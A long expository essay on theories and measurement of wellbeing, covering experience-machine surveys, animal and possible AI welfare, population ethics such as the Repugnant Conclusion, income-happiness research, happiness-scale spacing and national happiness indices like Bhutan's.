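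The 42% in the first version is also far above the 16% of Weijers's students who accepted Nozick's original offer. In his newer story, the machine would remove health problems, and a participant had already tried it and enjoyed it. People who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. These patterns are tentative because he tested many personal characteristics without correcting for how many he tested.

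Two other experiments tested whether different groups would answer differently. In 2018, Guido Löhr found that professional philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across several versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored some of the story's conditions or added details. In 2021, K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which all sentient beings are plugged into a machine that gives constant, drug-like pleasure without an imaginary world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. But because she asked about everyone's future, participants may have been judging what is right for humanity instead of what is good for each individual.

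Surveys of what people choose can't establish what is good for them, but they can test philosophers' claims that almost everybody shares the intuition and that only the value of reality can explain it. The experiments show that small changes in wording greatly change people's answers, so philosophers should put less weight on reactions to the tank. Nozick's example of the deceived artist is less vulnerable to this criticism because it doesn't involve asking anyone to give up a familiar life, and it remains a good reason to doubt that pleasant experience is all that is good for a person.

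### Trading happiness for other goods

Many people face more realistic choices than the one about the tank, such as whether to take a better-paid job that would leave them more tired. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 Americans about such decisions. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said which option would make them happier or more satisfied with life, and also which they would choose.

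The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, though agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95% depending on the question and the group. It was lowest in scenarios based on decisions that students considered important in their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what people chose. When people did not choose the option they expected to make them happier, they tended to choose the one that offered a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. They were also more likely to choose the better-paid option than to say it would make them happier.

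Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey twice, weeks or months apart, and the differences remained, so careless answers cannot easily explain all of this. The four goods are not equally strong evidence against hedonism. A mother who accepts a duller job so her children will be happier can still believe only happiness is good for anyone. Purpose and control are stronger evidence, because people seem to want them for more than the happiness they expect from them. Status is harder to interpret, because people who give up some of their own happiness for it may value it for itself or may be making a mistake.

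These choices were hypothetical. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and colleagues studied real ones by surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. The students also ranked them by how happy they expected to be there. The two rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige. Rankings by expected life satisfaction came closer to the actual choices than rankings by expected happiness.

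In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to weigh different levels of happiness against different levels of income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to everything except health. They also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with their lives.

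The preference for feeling good gives hedonists some support, but it is a difficulty for Layard and De Neve, who measure wellbeing by life satisfaction. It also seems to conflict with what Benjamin and colleagues found. Perhaps people value pleasant feelings most when asked about them directly in a survey, but think about their lives as a whole when they make particular decisions. In both sets of results, happiness is an important aim for most people but not their only one.

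The exception for health is hard to interpret. A hedonist can say that people want health because illness usually makes them miserable, and that respondents found it hard to imagine being ill and happy. Adler and colleagues checked this by asking respondents whether the scenarios were believable. Only about 15% doubted each one, and the health scenarios seemed no less credible than the rest. But someone who believes that a person can be ill and happy may still be unwilling to risk becoming ill.

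A follow-up survey of 4,000 people, *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), makes such averages harder to use. It found that happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. The title suggests one explanation, that people prefer what they already have, much as De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine. Happy people may also know better what they would lose by being unhappy, which is how Mill would have interpreted the result, or people who care most about happiness may have arranged their lives to get it.

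## Whose welfare counts and how it is added up

A society that aims to promote flourishing or happiness has to decide whose lives to consider. Choosing "human flourishing" as the aim excludes other animals without justifying their exclusion. It also leaves open whether a larger flourishing population is better than a smaller one, and how much flourishing would make up for somebody else's misery.

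### Why human?

Bentham included animals in his sum. Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, quotes Bentham's observation that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Bentham concluded that the question about animals is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk.

Singer reaches the same view by asking what people mean when they say that all human beings are equal. He thinks they mean that similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them, since human beings plainly differ in intelligence, strength and kindness. If greater intelligence doesn't entitle one person to use another for her own ends, it doesn't entitle humans to use animals either. Singer draws the boundary at sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things, because anything without it, such as a stone, has no interests to weigh. A mouse can suffer, so it has an interest in not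 being kicked along the road.

This principle does not require treating everyone alike. A pig would not benefit from a vote, and a person may lose more by dying than a hen does, because the person had plans for the future. But it does rule out keeping hens in cramped cages all their lives so that people can have slightly cheaper food.

Opponents often answer that only human beings have reason, language or a moral sense. Singer replies that some human beings lack them too. A newborn baby and a person with severe brain damage are less aware of what is happening to them than a healthy adult ape. He asks whether a scientist who experiments on apes would use an orphaned baby instead, and thinks that anyone who refuses is relying on species alone. The baby's potential does not justify the distinction, because people with permanent brain damage lack that potential. Singer's argument is hard to answer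 for people who base human worth on mental abilities, but it is weaker against those who think that being human matters in itself.

Bernard Williams defended that position in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought critics of "speciesism", or favouring one's own species, wrongly assume that it requires believing that humans matter more to the universe. In his view nothing matters to the universe, and people need only say that humans matter more to *us*. Rescuers who hear that people are in a burning building send help without asking how rational those people are. Williams also denied that favouring humans resembles racism, because racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about their victims' abilities, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason that needs no further support.

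Williams imagined benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies, to show that people already recognise loyalty to their species as a reason for acting. The aliens propose to remove humanity's cultural peculiarities, and might conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without humans. Williams expected people to divide into collaborators and resisters, and thought the only question left would be which side a person was on.

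But the resisters might have other reasons. People can defend their lives and self-government without believing that a human's pain matters more than an alien's. Loyalty also has limits. A father may feed his own children before a stranger's, but he may not starve the stranger's children to buy his own a television. Williams accepted that concern for animals is part of a humane outlook, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies. His argument allows a society to put human beings first but not to ignore animals, and it leaves open how much priority humans can have.

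### Whether one theory fits every being

A society that counts animals' welfare needs to know what is good for them. Lin (2018), in *Welfare Invariabilism*, argues that the same theory of wellbeing is true of every being that has welfare, however much those beings differ. A hen and a poet enjoy different things, but pleasure could still be what benefits them both. Lin thinks his view rules out many existing theories. For example, if mice have wellbeing, it cannot consist in judging that one's life is going well, since mice make no such judgement.

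Perfectionists can also say that a creature of any species does well when it develops the capacities characteristic of its kind, such as reasoning for humans or scratching in the dirt for hens. But a theory this broad may cover beings that its supporters never considered.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the standard theories to language agents, which are programs that add a memory and a planning procedure to a large language model. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville that researchers built in 2023, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions. On many theories, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On these theories the agent wanted the party, so a desire theorist seems committed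 to saying that a successful party was good for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents can also have knowledge and achievements, which appear on many objective lists. Their case is weaker under hedonism. They think language agents probably have no pleasure if it is a distinctive feeling, but might have some if it is just an experience that one wants to have.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a program that feels nothing could still have welfare, though most people will object that nothing can be good for it. Their principle, Simple Connection, holds that a being has welfare if and only if it can possess at least one of the things that make lives go better. Desire theorists and list theorists already believe that a person's life can improve without feeling any different, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask why a being must be able to feel to have welfare at all. They imagine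 a creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, then give it a constant mild pleasure unconnected to anything it does. The pleasure does not seem to turn its achievements into benefits.

In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that the pleasure makes no difference because it has nothing to do with the creature's desires. If the creature felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted, its success would seem good for it. He also points out that few people infer that orchids have welfare, even though an orchid can be healthy and health is plausibly one of the things that make lives go better. This is a good counterexample to Simple Connection. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could take health off the list, but Nussbaum and Reichlin both include it.

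*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) disputes an earlier step, arguing that the leading versions of the three theories do not imply that any current system has wellbeing. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses arguments on the other side, for caring whether a being is free and gets what it wants even if it experiences nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have settled the matter but recommend extreme caution. Their argument also challenges theories of human flourishing, because someone who says that knowledge benefits people whether or not they enjoy it has to explain why it would benefit only beings that can enjoy something.

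Kim (2025), in *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing*, considers methods that give human and AI wellbeing equal weight. Programs are easy to copy, so if they had any wellbeing and a society simply added it all up, enough copies would together have more wellbeing than the whole human population. The same problem arises without computers, because a large enough number of people with poor lives can have more total wellbeing than a smaller number with excellent ones.

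### More people or better lives

Suppose that 0 marks a life with no more good than bad in it for the person who lives it, and compare two possible populations:

| | Number of people | Wellbeing of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion | 8 |
| Z | 1,000 billion | 0.1 | 100 billion | 0.1 |

Anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing must accept that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, he called the larger population Z and imagined that its people never suffer, but have only "muzak and potatoes".

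An example of Parfit's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), is hard to reconcile with the view that people who never exist miss nothing and that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If a woman conceives now, an illness will give her child a permanent handicap. If she waits a few months, she will have a different child who is healthy. Suppose the first child's wellbeing would be 5 and the second's 8. Waiting does not benefit the first child, who would never exist, but most people think she should wait. Large public policies raise the same problem, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. If the identity of future people makes no difference, the simplest rule is to produce as much wellbeing as possible, and that rule leads to Z, the enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

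Parfit also found a route to Z that does not start from the total:

1. Begin with A, which has 10 billion people at 8. Add another 10 billion people at 5, without affecting anyone else. The new lives are well worth living, so the larger population, A+, does not seem worse than A.
2. Change A+ so that all 20 billion people are at 7, and call this B. The average rises from 6.5 to 7 and the inequality disappears, so B seems better than A+.
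3. If A+ is no worse than A and B is better than A+, then B is better than A.
4. Repeat the procedure. Add 20 billion people at 4 to B, then bring all 40 billion to 6. After enough rounds the population is enormous and its members' lives are barely worth living.

A critic might refuse to add people who will be worse off than everyone else. But suppose their arrival also raises the original population from 8 to 8.1, so that everyone who would have existed anyway is better off. Levelling everyone at 7 then takes 1.1 points from each of the original people and gives 2 points to each newcomer.

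Parfit attacked the third step in a 2016 paper. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he doubted whether "not worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next. A moderately successful career as a writer may be no worse than a career in law, and a career in law may be no worse than a very successful career as a writer. It does not follow that moderate success as a writer is no worse than great success. This objection blocks the argument for Z, but it does not show that A is better.

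### The average and its problems

Someone who cares only about average wellbeing can say directly that A is better than Z, because the average is 8 in A and 0.1 in Z. But they must also say that a single person at 8.1 is better than ten billion people at 8. Even more strangely, if the only person alive is in torment at −10, adding a million people at −9.9 improves the world because it raises the average.

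Anyone who goes by average welfare must sometimes prefer adding people whose lives are worse than nothing to adding people whose lives are good. If 100 million people at −5 join the ten billion in A, the average falls to about 7.87. If a billion people at 6 join instead, it falls to about 7.82. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

Layard and De Neve use a form of average, WELLBYs per person born. They point out that if extra births counted, raising the birth rate would be one of the cheapest ways to increase future welfare, even if it left each person worse off. Leaving births out is a reasonable simplification when evaluating a bus service or a hospital, but not a policy that works mainly by changing how many people there are. If a government pays for fertility treatment, their method counts the parents' joy but none of the welfare in the child's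 life. It also leaves out most of the loss from extinction, because people who are never born do not lower the average for people who are.

Other philosophers subtract a critical level from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total. If that level is 2, each life in Z counts as −1.9 and Z is far worse than A. But adding lives between 0 and 2 then makes the world worse, although those lives are worth living. Adding thirteen people at 1 counts as −13, while adding one person in torment at −10 counts as −12, so this view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. The choice of 2 as the level is also hard to justify.

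Another proposal gives each additional happy life less weight than the one before, so that their combined value never passes a ceiling. If A's value is already above the ceiling for lives like those in Z, no number of those lives can outweigh A. But few people would put a ceiling on the badness of suffering. Without one, a world with a million happy people and one miserable person could be good, while a much larger world with the same proportions would be bad.

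Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking of populations by wellbeing alone that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three results that most people reject. Two of these results are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. One of the conditions is that if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better. Another is, roughly, that enough excellent lives can make up for one life with wellbeing slightly below 0.

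These judgements contradict one another, so everyone has to give up at least one. The theorem does not show which one. It also does not support the idea that all theories are equally bad, since some of the judgements may be much easier to give up than others. Rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid the problem, because, as Arrhenius and Andersson observe in *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), it faces every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. Accepting Z does not fully avoid it either. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius replaced the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker one, and the contradiction remained.

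### Mozart and potatoes

Parfit suggested that wellbeing may not add up in this way. On the way from A to Z, people might lose Mozart's music first, then Haydn's, and then Venice. If the best things in life are better than any quantity of lesser ones, no number of lives with muzak and potatoes could make up for losing them. Mill made a similar claim about higher pleasures.

Arrhenius found a difficulty with this idea. A series of days could run from the best to a day of muzak and potatoes, with each kind of day only slightly worse than the one before, perhaps by a pinprick. If some number of the best days outranks any number of the worst, then somewhere in the series some number of one kind of day must outrank any number of the next kind. A difference as small as a pinprick would then matter more than any number of additional days.

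A defender can deny that such a series exists. Losing the ability to love other people, for instance, may not break down into slight losses. This reply is plausible for love and understanding, but less so for Mozart, since a person who has never heard his music can have an excellent life. The reply could also weaken several of Arrhenius's theorems, which depend on moving from very good lives to very bad ones by slight steps. A society that adopted Parfit's idea would need to agree on which things are best, and the people who decided might just choose what they enjoy.

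### Whether suffering comes first

On the total view, enough mild contentment can outweigh terrible suffering. Suppose 10 billion people live in torment at −10 while 2,000 billion others live at 0.1. The total is 100 billion, so this world ranks above A, where everyone is at 8. Many people find this harder to accept than Z, because the people in torment get nothing in return.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that suffering and happiness are not symmetrical, because a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while a person who is doing well makes no similar appeal to become happier. He therefore wanted governments to aim for the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness, and to share unavoidable suffering as equally as possible. He also thought people agree more easily about evils to remove than about an ideal society,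 and that rulers who try to make others happy tend to impose their own ideas of happiness.

Popper's argument is persuasive as a rule for governments. As a claim about what is good, it can mean several things. Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters. Others say that extreme suffering takes priority over everything else, or that suffering counts for more than happiness. Giving suffering more weight does not remove the problem. If suffering counts three times as much, the world with 10 billion people in torment totals −100 billion, but doubling the number of contented people brings it back to 100 billion.

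A stricter view denies that happiness can make up for another person's misery. Knutsson, who holds a suffering-focused view, notes that Arrhenius's theorems assume a satisfactory theory must allow this kind of compensation. Someone who rejects that assumption can avoid the conclusions of at least some of the theorems. A serious drawback is that if happy lives can never make up for a single mild headache in someone else's life, a world of ten billion superb lives and one headache may be worse than an empty world.

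In 1958 R. N. Smart made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Any future will contain some suffering, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering ought to use it. Williams gave a related warning that if people really felt all the world's suffering impartially, it would be an unbearable nightmare, and they would destroy the planet if they could. He aimed this at utilitarians such as Singer, but, as Singer complained, it works only against those who leave happiness out of the calculation.

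People with suffering-focused views can reply that killing violates people's rights, however much suffering it prevents, or that a real attempt would probably fail and cause enormous suffering. These are good reasons not to use the weapon, but they do not apply if everyone becomes infertile and humanity dies out peacefully. David Benatar accepts that such an end would be good. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On his view, people should stop having children, although those who already exist usually have a strong interest in staying alive.

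Knutsson argues that the objection also applies to ordinary utilitarians, who have a reason to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if doing so would increase total welfare. He is right that both theories face the problem. This helps a negative utilitarian argue against a utilitarian, but not against someone who thinks that people have rights and that their happiness is good too. Such a person can still adopt most of Popper's priorities, such as relieving severe pain before funding concerts and refusing to make one person suffer for another's enjoyment, without thinking that an empty world would be an improvement.

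### What a society would do differently

These disagreements affect ordinary decisions. Suppose a ban on cages would lower the wellbeing of each of 5 million shoppers by 0.001 of a point and raise that of each of 1 million hens by 0.1 of a point. The shoppers would lose 5,000 points in total and the hens would gain 100,000. The ban is worthwhile unless a hen's gain counts for less than a twentieth of an equal human gain. A follower of Williams might give hens' gains that little weight. Singer could not, though he might doubt that the hens would gain so much.

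Suppose a government can pay a couple to have another child, whose wellbeing would be 6 in a country where the average is 7. The payment would lower everyone else's wellbeing by 2 points in total. On the total view, wellbeing rises by 4, so the government should pay. On the average view, the child makes things slightly worse, even without the loss to everyone else. Layard and De Neve would count only the 2 points lost. Knutsson would consider what the child might suffer, how it might harm others, and the fact that it cannot consent to being born. Someone who shared Parfit's concern for the best things in life would ask whether a growing population could keep them.

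The choice of view matters most for policies to prevent extinction. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) explain in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for preventing extinction for the sake of the distant future is easiest to make if it is better for more happy people to exist. Some philosophers hold that extinction would be neutral or even good, apart from its effects on people alive at the time. The case for building institutions that protect whoever lives in the next few centuries requires fewer controversial assumptions.

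Governments often do not need to settle questions of population ethics before choosing a policy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, question whether disagreement about population ethics leaves governments unable to know what to do about climate change. A policy that prevents famine, for example, can reduce suffering and raise both average and total welfare. But the main effect of paying people to have children is to create people who would not otherwise have existed, so a government has to decide whether their happiness is a reason to adopt the policy.

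## Whether governments can measure and pursue happiness

A government that has decided whose happiness counts still has to find out how happy those people are. Most attempts rely on surveys, and a country's ranking can depend heavily on the survey question used.

### What surveys ask

The Gallup World Poll typically interviews about 1,000 people a year in each country. Interviewers ask them to imagine a ladder whose steps run from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say where they stand now. Many national surveys ask instead how satisfied people are with their lives, also from 0 to 10. Gallup's interviewers also ask whether, on the previous day, people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting, and whether they felt worried, sad or angry.

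The annual *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by how people rate their lives on the ladder, not by how happy they feel. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest edition, explains that feelings follow the events of the day, while ladder answers are more stable and reflect the circumstances of a whole life. A hedonist would prefer a ranking by feelings, which would look different. Finland leads on the ladder with 7.76, Afghanistan is last with 1.45, and eight of the top ten are Western industrial countries. But the top ten for positive emotions includes six Latin American countries and only one from Western Europe.

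Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average ladder scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. People under 25 became happier in 85 of the 136 countries, but in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand their scores fell by an average of 0.86 points, almost as large as the gap between Finland and 20th-ranked Czechia. Average incomes rose in all four countries over the same period, so a government that tracked only national income would have missed the fall.

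The survey is better at detecting such a change than at explaining it. The World Happiness Report (2026) argues that heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, alongside many other causes. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, Helliwell and colleagues found that the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media. A government might therefore do more good by helping pupils feel at home at school than by reducing their social media use, although some girls may feel they belong because they are already happy.

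People's answers to wellbeing surveys carry information. Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *A Happy Choice*, defend wellbeing as the goal of government and collect evidence that other people can check what respondents report. Friends and interviewers tend to agree with a person's own rating. Workers who report low job satisfaction are more likely to quit, and married people who report low wellbeing are more likely to separate.

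The answers are also noisy. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a government surveys 1,000 people this year and another 1,000 next year. Chance could easily shift the average by up to 0.18 points, which is more than most policies could achieve across a population. To detect a change of 0.05 points, the government would need to survey more than 12,000 people each year.

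### Whether growth makes a country happier

In 1974, Easterlin found that Americans' average self-reported happiness had not risen between 1956 and 1970, although national income had grown by nearly half. Yet at any one time, richer Americans tended to be happier than poorer ones. He suggested that people judge their income against what others have, and want more as they grow richer. If Ann earns £40,000, Ben earns £20,000, and each cares only about how their incomes compare, Ann will be happier than Ben, but doubling both incomes will make neither of them happier.

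The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008, using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied, and that the relationship was about as strong between countries as within them. Satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income would add about the same amount, whether from £10,000 to £20,000 or from £50,000 to £100,000. They found no income beyond which the gains stopped. They also argued that changes in the wording of Japanese surveys had hidden a rise in satisfaction there, though they accepted that Americans had not become happier.

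Easterlin replied that comparing countries at one time cannot show what growth does to happiness, and that over ten years or more, happiness had not risen more in faster-growing countries. Frijters and colleagues mostly agree with him about rich countries. They add that recessions hurt mainly through unemployment, citing Britain, where employment held up fairly well after the 2008 financial crisis and life satisfaction soon resumed its rise.

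In Helliwell and colleagues' statistical model comparing countries, doubling national income per head goes with a ladder score about 0.21 points higher, if health, social support and three other factors stay the same. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who have someone to count on goes with a score 0.28 points higher. The income figure understates the full benefit of income, because rich countries can also buy better health. But the researchers find no significant link between national income and positive emotions, so a hedonist has less reason than a supporter of the ladder to make growth a priority.

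A separate dispute concerned whether money stops improving people's feelings above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily happiness levelled off at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked 33,391 working Americans at random moments how they felt, found that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found both patterns. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. For most people it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000.

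Kahneman and Deaton missed the rise among happier people because they used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had smiled often the day before. Most people with high incomes gave nearly all the happy answers, so the questions could not distinguish a fairly happy person from a very happy one. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test, which reveals little about how clever healthy people are because most of them pass it easily.

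The joint paper resolves the dispute about feelings but not the one about growth, because it compares Americans with different incomes instead of following a country as it grows. It also shows that income matters little compared with other things. Typical happiness on $250,000 was only about five points out of 100 higher than on $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was a weekday or a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the remaining misery at high incomes may come from grief, heartbreak or depression, which money does little to cure. If they are right, a government that aimed at happiness would spend more on treating depression than one that aimed at growth.

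### Whether the steps are equal

Averages like these assume that the steps on a scale are equally large. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns say how happy they are:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Town B | 28 | 42 | 30 | 1.02 | 1.74 |

Town B is ahead under the first scoring. Town A is ahead under the second, in which the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". We cannot tell from the answers alone which scoring is right, because they give the order of the three levels but not the distances between them.

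Different spacing can change the result because Town B has more people at both ends. If one group had at least as large a share of people above every cut-off, no spacing could put it behind. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that even this does not settle which group is happier, because people in the same category can differ in how happy they are. In their example, 55% of both groups are "not too happy", but 20% of group A are "very happy" compared with 15% of group B. Any scoring of the three categories puts A ahead. But if happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and the boundaries between the categories are set at 0 and 1, the averages are −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B, which puts B ahead. Group A's curve must be wider to put more people above 1, and because more than half the group lies below 0, the wider curve also makes its unhappy members unhappier.

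Bond and Lang conclude that such surveys can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average without further assumptions. Whether Easterlin's finding holds, for instance, depends on how happiness is assumed to be distributed. In the published version of the paper, Bond and Lang (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions. They accept that happiness scores are correlated with health and other good outcomes, but point out that school test scores are too, even though the steps between those scores are not equal either.

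Some of the spacings between scale points that would reverse a result are hard to believe. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research* that reversals usually require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it roughly evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested whether people use the scale evenly in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, using four methods on 1,268 British adults. In one, they told half the participants to treat every step as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's. In another, they asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their height in feet and inches.

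They scored the unevenness from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where a single step accounts for the whole difference between the worst and the best. The four methods gave scores between 0.105 and 0.151. They then rechecked published results from more than 80 papers. About 60% of the results could change direction if any spacing was allowed, but only about 20% could if the spacing was no more uneven than they considered plausible. This is a good answer to the claim that surveys can show almost nothing, but a one-in-five risk of getting the direction wrong is still serious.

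The sizes of effects are less reliable than their direction. Even a score as low as 0.15 is consistent with an 11-point scale on which each of the lower five steps is worth 1.45 and each of the upper five only 0.55. This spacing would reverse the earlier comparison between therapy for patients at 3 and a bus service for passengers at 7. The bus service won by 2,000 WELLBYs to 1,600 with equal steps, but the therapy wins by 2,320 to 1,100 with these. A prioritarian might also choose the therapy, but her reason would be that a gain matters more when it goes to someone at 3, not that the gain is larger.

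An official cannot simply correct for the uneven steps, because Kaiser and Lepinteur's four methods gave conflicting results about which steps are larger. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that the estimated harm of unemployment relative to a loss of income could vary tenfold, depending on which plausible spacing of the steps is assumed. A government can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment makes people unhappy, but much less confident about how much money would make up for it.

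### Happy countries and flourishing ones

Even a ladder with perfectly spaced rungs would measure only one idea of a good life. The Global Flourishing Study covers more, and is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report the first round, with 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories. They built an index from twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. One asks how far people agree that they understand their purpose in life, and another whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want.

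Some countries that do well on the ladder do much worse on this index. The table gives the places of seven countries among the study's 22, using Helliwell and colleagues' ladder averages and VanderWeele and colleagues' index:

| Country | Place on the ladder | Place on the flourishing index |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 13 |
| Israel | 2 | 2 |
| Mexico | 3 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 13 | 22 |
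| Indonesia | 14 | 1 |
| Egypt | 22 | 7 |

Richer countries tended to report more financial security and higher life evaluations, but often less meaning and worse relationships. A government that wanted to raise life evaluations might study Sweden, while one that wanted its citizens to have a sense of purpose and satisfying relationships might study Indonesia. VanderWeele and colleagues suspect that declining religion in rich countries may explain much of the pattern, and they do not say that growth destroys meaning. Their evidence is that people who attended services more than once a week scored 7.67 on the index and those who never attended scored 6.86, but these averages do not show that attendance causes the difference. Even if it did, liberals would object to a state that promoted worship for its citizens' own good.

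Life satisfaction seems to be closer to flourishing than Cantril's ladder is. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, found that in all 22 countries satisfaction was more closely related than the ladder to the other eleven items in a twelve-item flourishing index. Its average correlation was 0.52 with meaning and 0.46 with relationships, compared with 0.41 and 0.36 for the ladder. The ladder's correlations may be weaker because its image leads people to think about money and status. Satisfaction is also part of the index itself, so people may have answered it more like the questions around it.

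The choice of question also changes how important national income appears. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, also based on the Global Flourishing Study, reports that across countries income per head correlates at 0.58 with ladder scores, but at only 0.05 with life satisfaction and −0.08 with happiness. These estimates are rough because there are so few countries, but the gap is large. A finance minister who adopted the ladder would have a much stronger reason to pursue growth than one who adopted life satisfaction.

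VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating their averages as rankings, because translations differ and people in different cultures may use a scale differently. A country's rank can also vary between surveys. Indonesia came fifth on the ladder in the Global Flourishing Study but would come 14th among the same countries using the *World Happiness Report*'s averages, even though Gallup collected both sets of answers.

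The study also includes no low-income countries, and the two measures agree more closely when poor countries are included. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, reports a correlation of 0.75 between the ladder and a different index of flourishing. The top three countries on the ladder, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, ranked lower on flourishing, at 13th, 22nd and 12th, but these are still high ranks. The choice between happiness and flourishing may therefore make little difference to what the government of a very poor country should do first, though it matters more in rich countries.

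The index is also a poor measure of flourishing as Nussbaum or Aristotle understood it. People can say that they always act to promote good even if they do not, and a woman who has adapted to hardship may say that her life is full of purpose. The index's twelve questions also leave out education, which is among Indonesia's weakest results in the study.

### Bhutan, New Zealand and Britain

Bhutan adopted the aim first. In the 1970s its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, declared that gross national happiness mattered more than gross national product, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to promote conditions for pursuing it. The official index covers 33 indicators in nine areas, including health, sleep, community life, the environment and knowledge of traditional customs. A person counts as happy if she has enough of about two-thirds of them, after weighting. The index is calculated as

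1 − (share of people who are not yet happy × average share of indicators in which they fall short)

In the 2022 survey, about 48% of people counted as happy, up from about 41% in 2010. The other 52%, classed as "not yet happy", fell short in about 42% of the weighted indicators on average, so the index was about 0.78.

Despite its name, this index measures flourishing according to a list that officials and researchers drew up. A cheerful farmer who sleeps badly and knows few traditional customs could count as not yet happy. The emphasis on a national culture also did harm. In the early 1990s, after the government had imposed rules on dress and language, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were expelled. Rawls and Nozick wanted rights to come first because a state can sincerely pursue happiness and still leave a minority out of it.

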